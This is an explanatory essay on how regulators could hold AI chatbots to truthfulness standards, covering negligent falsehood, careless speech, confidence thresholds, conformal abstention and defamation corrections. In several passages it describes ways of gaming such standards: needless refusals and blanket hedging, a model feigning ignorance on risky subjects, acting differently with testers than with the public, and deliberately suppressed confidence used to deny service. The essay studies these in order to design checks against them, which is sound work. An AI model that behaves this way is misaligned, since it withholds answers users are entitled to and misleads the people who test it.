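Evans and colleagues would penalise a statement only if it meets two conditions. Evaluators must first find it unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known by the time they investigate. They must then find that an AI system could feasibly have recognised this when the statement was made. The particular system's ability doesn't matter, because otherwise a company could escape liability by deploying a weak one.

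One way to apply the second test is to compare the statement with what similar systems say in the same situation. Suppose an AI salesman claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If nearly every comparable system gives a more accurate answer or says "I don't know", the claim is negligent. The comparison doesn't work if one company dominates the market or all the sellers' systems exaggerate for the same reason.

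The alternative is to have evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and to train a group of benchmark models to predict these scores. A statement is negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark models both score it below a set threshold, say 0.3. If a chatbot says that Ruth Pellow got her doctorate from Manchester, evaluators who have the staff directory might score this at 0.02, and benchmark models without it at 0.2. The claim is negligent because its low accuracy was predictable even without the directory. If a respected newspaper had wrongly reported Manchester, the benchmark score might be 0.9, and the error would be excusable.

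The proposal involves two kinds of institution, certifiers that test a system before its release and adjudicators that judge statements people challenge afterwards. Certification alone could miss rare errors. For example, a system that states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 answers has about a 5% chance of giving 3,000 test answers without one. A system might also behave differently with testers than with the public. Adjudicators see real conversations, but only if companies keep records of them. To limit the cost, Evans and colleagues suggest screening statements with cheap software and reserving expert panels or juries for difficult cases.

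Under this standard, expressing doubt makes a statement less likely to be negligent. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. A stated probability can be negligent only if it is clearly too high or too low. A model that gives 80% probability to claims that are true 70% of the time might never state a negligent falsehood, so evaluators would have to test calibration separately.

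The easiest way to game the standard is to hedge or decline. Evans and colleagues recognise that developers might surround every statement with caveats, but expect users to find this irritating and choose other systems. That may be too optimistic if companies face no penalty for hedged errors. The standard also relies on the market to discourage needless refusals. It is better suited to serious falsehoods, for which the proposed sanctions rise sharply. One suggested measure of severity is (1 − accuracy) raised to a power. Ten statements with an accuracy of 0.9 count as much as one complete falsehood if the power is 1, but only a hundredth as much if it is 3.

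### A duty to reduce careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They are mainly concerned with errors too subtle to support a lawsuit, which they call careless speech. This is text that a reader would reasonably take as factual but that has at least one defect, such as small inaccuracies, missing context, reliance on a single school of thought, or no sources. They argue that the harm to science, education and public knowledge accumulates over time, so laws that compensate individual injuries rarely cover it.

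An answer is also defective if it leaves out a needed sign of uncertainty, for instance when the training data contains few relevant sources or the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A lucky guess that Pellow studied at Leeds, stated without a hedge, would therefore be careless speech even though it is true. This brings the proposal closer to calibrated honesty than any rule that checks only whether an answer is true.

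Wachter and colleagues would require providers to align their models with reliable and varied sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in decisions about contentious subjects. The University of Oxford's summary of the proposal, *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, adds that providers should disclose their models' limitations and build fact checking and confidence scores into outputs.

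The proposal sets no numerical standard for any of this. A company could publish long reports and display a confidence score that nobody had checked against results. Wachter and colleagues also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an output is careless speech, which would make penalties hard to apply consistently. A regulator would need more exact measures to enforce the duty.

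### Who decides what is true?

Both proposals require someone to settle factual disputes, and a government could use that power for censorship or propaganda. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true, and that the duty should concern how providers investigate and justify claims. Mittelstadt warns in the University of Oxford summary that companies' own guardrails could also let a few large firms decide which sources are reliable and "ultimately what is true".

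When people who investigate a question thoroughly still disagree, as they do about the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues would have evaluators penalise only overconfidence. Many rulings would be provisional, and earlier ones would not strongly bind later evaluators.

These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide which questions are settled. Evans and colleagues point out that a carmaker could easily have its AI state a car's fuel consumption, but a health agency would have had more difficulty in mid-2020 having its AI say that COVID-19 was airborne. A mandatory standard in the United States would also face the First Amendment objections that critics raised against the FTC's proposal. A voluntary certificate or a term in a government contract might be easier to introduce.

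### Rules based on test results

Testers can avoid many of these disputes by choosing questions with settled answers. The table compares five designs that rely on testing or records.

| Design | What it requires | Who would measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds by domain | The model answers only above a published probability of being correct | Independent testers with unpublished questions | Class risky questions under a lenient domain |
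| Joint reporting | The developer publishes coverage, error rate and calibration for the same questions | Independent testers | Add easy questions to the test |
| Limits on error and needless refusal | The model stays below both limits | Independent testers who also ask for best guesses | Make the model guess badly on questions it has declined |
| Defence for calibrated doubt | Doubt about a specific claim matches its chance of being false | A court, using the company's records | Hedge every answer |
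| Duties of process and correction | The company tests its model and corrects reported errors | A regulator or government buyer | Produce paperwork, or block a subject entirely |

A regulator might set how cautious a model should be by choosing a confidence threshold, such as 95% for questions about drug interactions and 50% for film trivia. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include their scoring rule with each question, and their results suggest that this would encourage developers to reduce errors. Without an announced rule, making GPT-5 check its answers for consistency lowered its accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out. With a penalty of one point per error stated in the prompt, the check raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 points per 100 questions.

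But users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model might follow a threshold in a test and ignore it in ordinary use, so testers should also ask ordinary questions from each domain without mentioning one. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The abstention rate alone is not enough, because a small change in wording can raise it.

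Testers should judge compliance by the accuracy of answers near the confidence threshold, because confident answers can offset doubtful ones in an average over all the answers given. If the threshold is 95%, the least certain answers the model gives should still be right at least 95% of the time, and its best guesses on questions it narrowly declines should be right less often.

### Finding needless refusals

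Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 70 of 100 questions and get seven wrong, so their coverage and error rates are the same. When testers ask for best guesses on the other 30 questions, the first chatbot gets nine right and the second gets 27. If the threshold for answering is a 75% chance of being right, the first had good reason to decline, but the second withheld answers that were right 90% of the time. A joint report should therefore include these best guesses along with coverage, errors and calibration.

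The same comparison gives a fairer limit on refusals than China's 5% cap, which could penalise a model for admitting it doesn't know. A regulator could limit refusals only on questions where the model's best answers are right more often than the threshold requires. The model would then never have to guess to meet the limit.

Some testers already score errors and refusals separately. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a language-model testing system that treats "I don't know" as safe in its hallucination tests. This could hide over-refusal, so the system penalises over-refusal in another test. Publishing both scores helps only if the questions are representative. A developer could halve its reported error rate by adding as many easy questions as there were hard ones, so an independent tester should choose the questions.

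A developer might also train a model to claim ignorance about risky subjects and give poor guesses when pressed. Evans and colleagues note that without reliable tools for inspecting a model, evaluators have only indirect evidence of whether a model that says "I don't know" really doesn't know. Evaluators could ask related follow-up questions and check whether the model uses the information it claims not to have elsewhere.

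*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a similar kind of deception, in which an institution deliberately lowers a model's confidence on selected cases and then denies people a service on the pretext that the model is unsure. A lender might do this to applicants from one neighbourhood. The proposed safeguard checks calibration on a reference set of cases. If the model is right 95% of the time when it reports 50% confidence, someone may have suppressed its confidence. A cryptographic proof then shows that the reported confidence came from the model actually in use, without revealing how that model works. An auditor should choose the reference set, because it would have to include the kinds of case the institution targeted.

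### Conformal abstention

A good test result doesn't guarantee that a model will make few errors on new questions. Conformal abstention can provide such a guarantee under certain conditions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested a version that works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face.
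2. For each question, record the model's main answer and ten further answers. Ask the model how many of the ten agree with the main one, and use that number as its confidence score.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of questions that the model answers wrongly.
4. Find the lowest score threshold at which (wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.
5. Answer a new question only if its score reaches the threshold.

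With 199 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the model can give at most nine wrong answers, because the rule counts the next question as an error as a precaution, and (9 + 1) / 200 is exactly 5%. If the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the average chance of a wrong answer to the new question is at most 5%. Random draws from the same collection meet this condition.

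In experiments with Google's Gemini Pro on two sets of questions, the method reliably kept errors within the chosen limit. On the set with longer answers, it also abstained less than methods based on token probabilities.

A regulator relying on this guarantee would need to know that it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. A model that answers 10 out of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe use requires controlling errors among the answers given. That is harder because this error rate can rise or fall when the threshold goes up.

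A model that always abstains makes no errors and meets any error limit, so the rule also needs a limit on needless refusal. Sometimes the method forces complete abstention, because it relies on disagreement between answers and can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. If the model gives a unanimous false answer to 6% of questions, it can meet a 5% error limit only by answering nothing.

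The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of graded questions, and the set a company uses may be unrepresentative. With 1,000 questions, the basic method leaves a safety margin of about 0.1 percentage points. To be 95% sure that the limit holds for its own set, a company using one simple method would need about 3.9 points. Grading adds more uncertainty. On the longer answers, a common word-matching method misjudged 45 of 100 replies. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead used a language model, which made four mistakes after calibration. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to five points higher than the measured one.

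Some related methods make an answer vaguer instead of withholding it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes rewriting uncertain claims as more general ones, which would be honest but could leave the user with little information. An earlier method, Conformal Factuality, chooses the most specific version of a claim that meets the guaranteed error limit. A regulator could likewise count an answer as needlessly vague if a more specific one would also have met the limit.

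### When the questions change

Suppose a company calibrates its chatbot on general knowledge. The chatbot's confidence score reaches the threshold for answering on 60% of questions, and 5% of those answers are wrong, so it answers 3% of all questions wrongly. Then a professional association adopts the chatbot, and users start asking about little-known engineers. The chatbot still answers 60% of questions, but 40% of those answers are wrong, so it now answers 24% of all questions wrongly. Its confidence scores look the same as before, so they don't reveal the increase in errors.

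A filter calibrated on one set of questions may not work as well on another. When Moon calibrated a filter on trivia and applied it to more obscure questions at a 75% threshold, it scored worse than a simple instruction in the prompt to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The thresholds in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* are also not guaranteed to hold if the questions change.

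Regulators could require companies to recalibrate regularly on recent questions from actual users, separately for each domain. They could also make certificates expire when the model or its use changes substantially. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting as it receives partial feedback and doesn't assume that questions follow a fixed pattern. The method still depends on the quality of that feedback, and users who don't know where Pellow studied are unlikely to report a wrong answer about her doctorate.

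### A defence for specific doubt

A legislature could reduce the penalty for a false answer if the company had given an accurate warning about that particular claim. The company would have to prove that:

- the doubt appeared beside the claim, in words an ordinary reader would understand;
- claims with similar wording in that domain are true about as often as readers take the words to imply;
- the model's hedged claims are wrong much more often than its unhedged ones.

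A general disclaimer would not qualify for this defence because it accompanies every answer. The company should bear the burden of proof because it has the records. A recorded confidence score may now be used as evidence against the company, but under this defence the same record could help it. Government buyers could apply the same test in their contracts, since the US procurement rules already require models to acknowledge some kinds of uncertainty.

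To check that claims worded to suggest 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, give or take five percentage points, a company needs to grade about 320 answers with that wording in each domain. It could reasonably do this for three or four standard phrases, but hardly for every way of expressing doubt.

Few companies could rely on the defence today without adjusting their models' stated confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites tests in which every model overstated its confidence on short factual questions. According to the review, training models to express uncertainty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

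The defence should reduce the penalty without removing it, or companies would do best to hedge every answer. The third condition also discourages hedging everything, because a company with no unhedged answers for comparison would fail it.

### The person named in a false answer

A user can take a hedge into account and look for other evidence, but a hedged statement can still ruin the reputation of the person it names, even if the hedge is perfectly calibrated. The defence should therefore apply to official penalties and to claims by users, but not to defamation claims by people like Pellow.

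The objection is that strict liability would make companies refuse to discuss anyone's misconduct, including misconduct that a court has confirmed. One answer is to apply strict liability to only some remedies. In the Munich case, the order to stop did not depend on fault, but damages normally would. A legislature could also require companies to correct false accusations regardless of fault.

In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the chairman of a food-supplement company, after Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside his name. The court held that Google must prevent similar violations once someone reports one, but did not require it to filter every suggestion in advance. Wachter and colleagues consider this ruling the most promising basis in existing law for a broader duty of truth. They acknowledge that the chairman won because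 the suggestions damaged his reputation, so courts might not extend the same protection to subtler errors.

A duty to correct errors is also more realistic than a guarantee of truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. It concludes that, if this is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors. A regulator could require companies to test their models, publish the results, and correct proven falsehoods by a deadline.

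A company might meet the deadline by blocking the person's name, as OpenAI apparently did with Brian Hood. The regulator should therefore ask the chatbot about the person many times after a correction, to check that it no longer makes the false claim and still gives true information. If Pellow complains, for example, the chatbot should stop accusing her of falsifying safety tests but still be able to say which bridges she designed.
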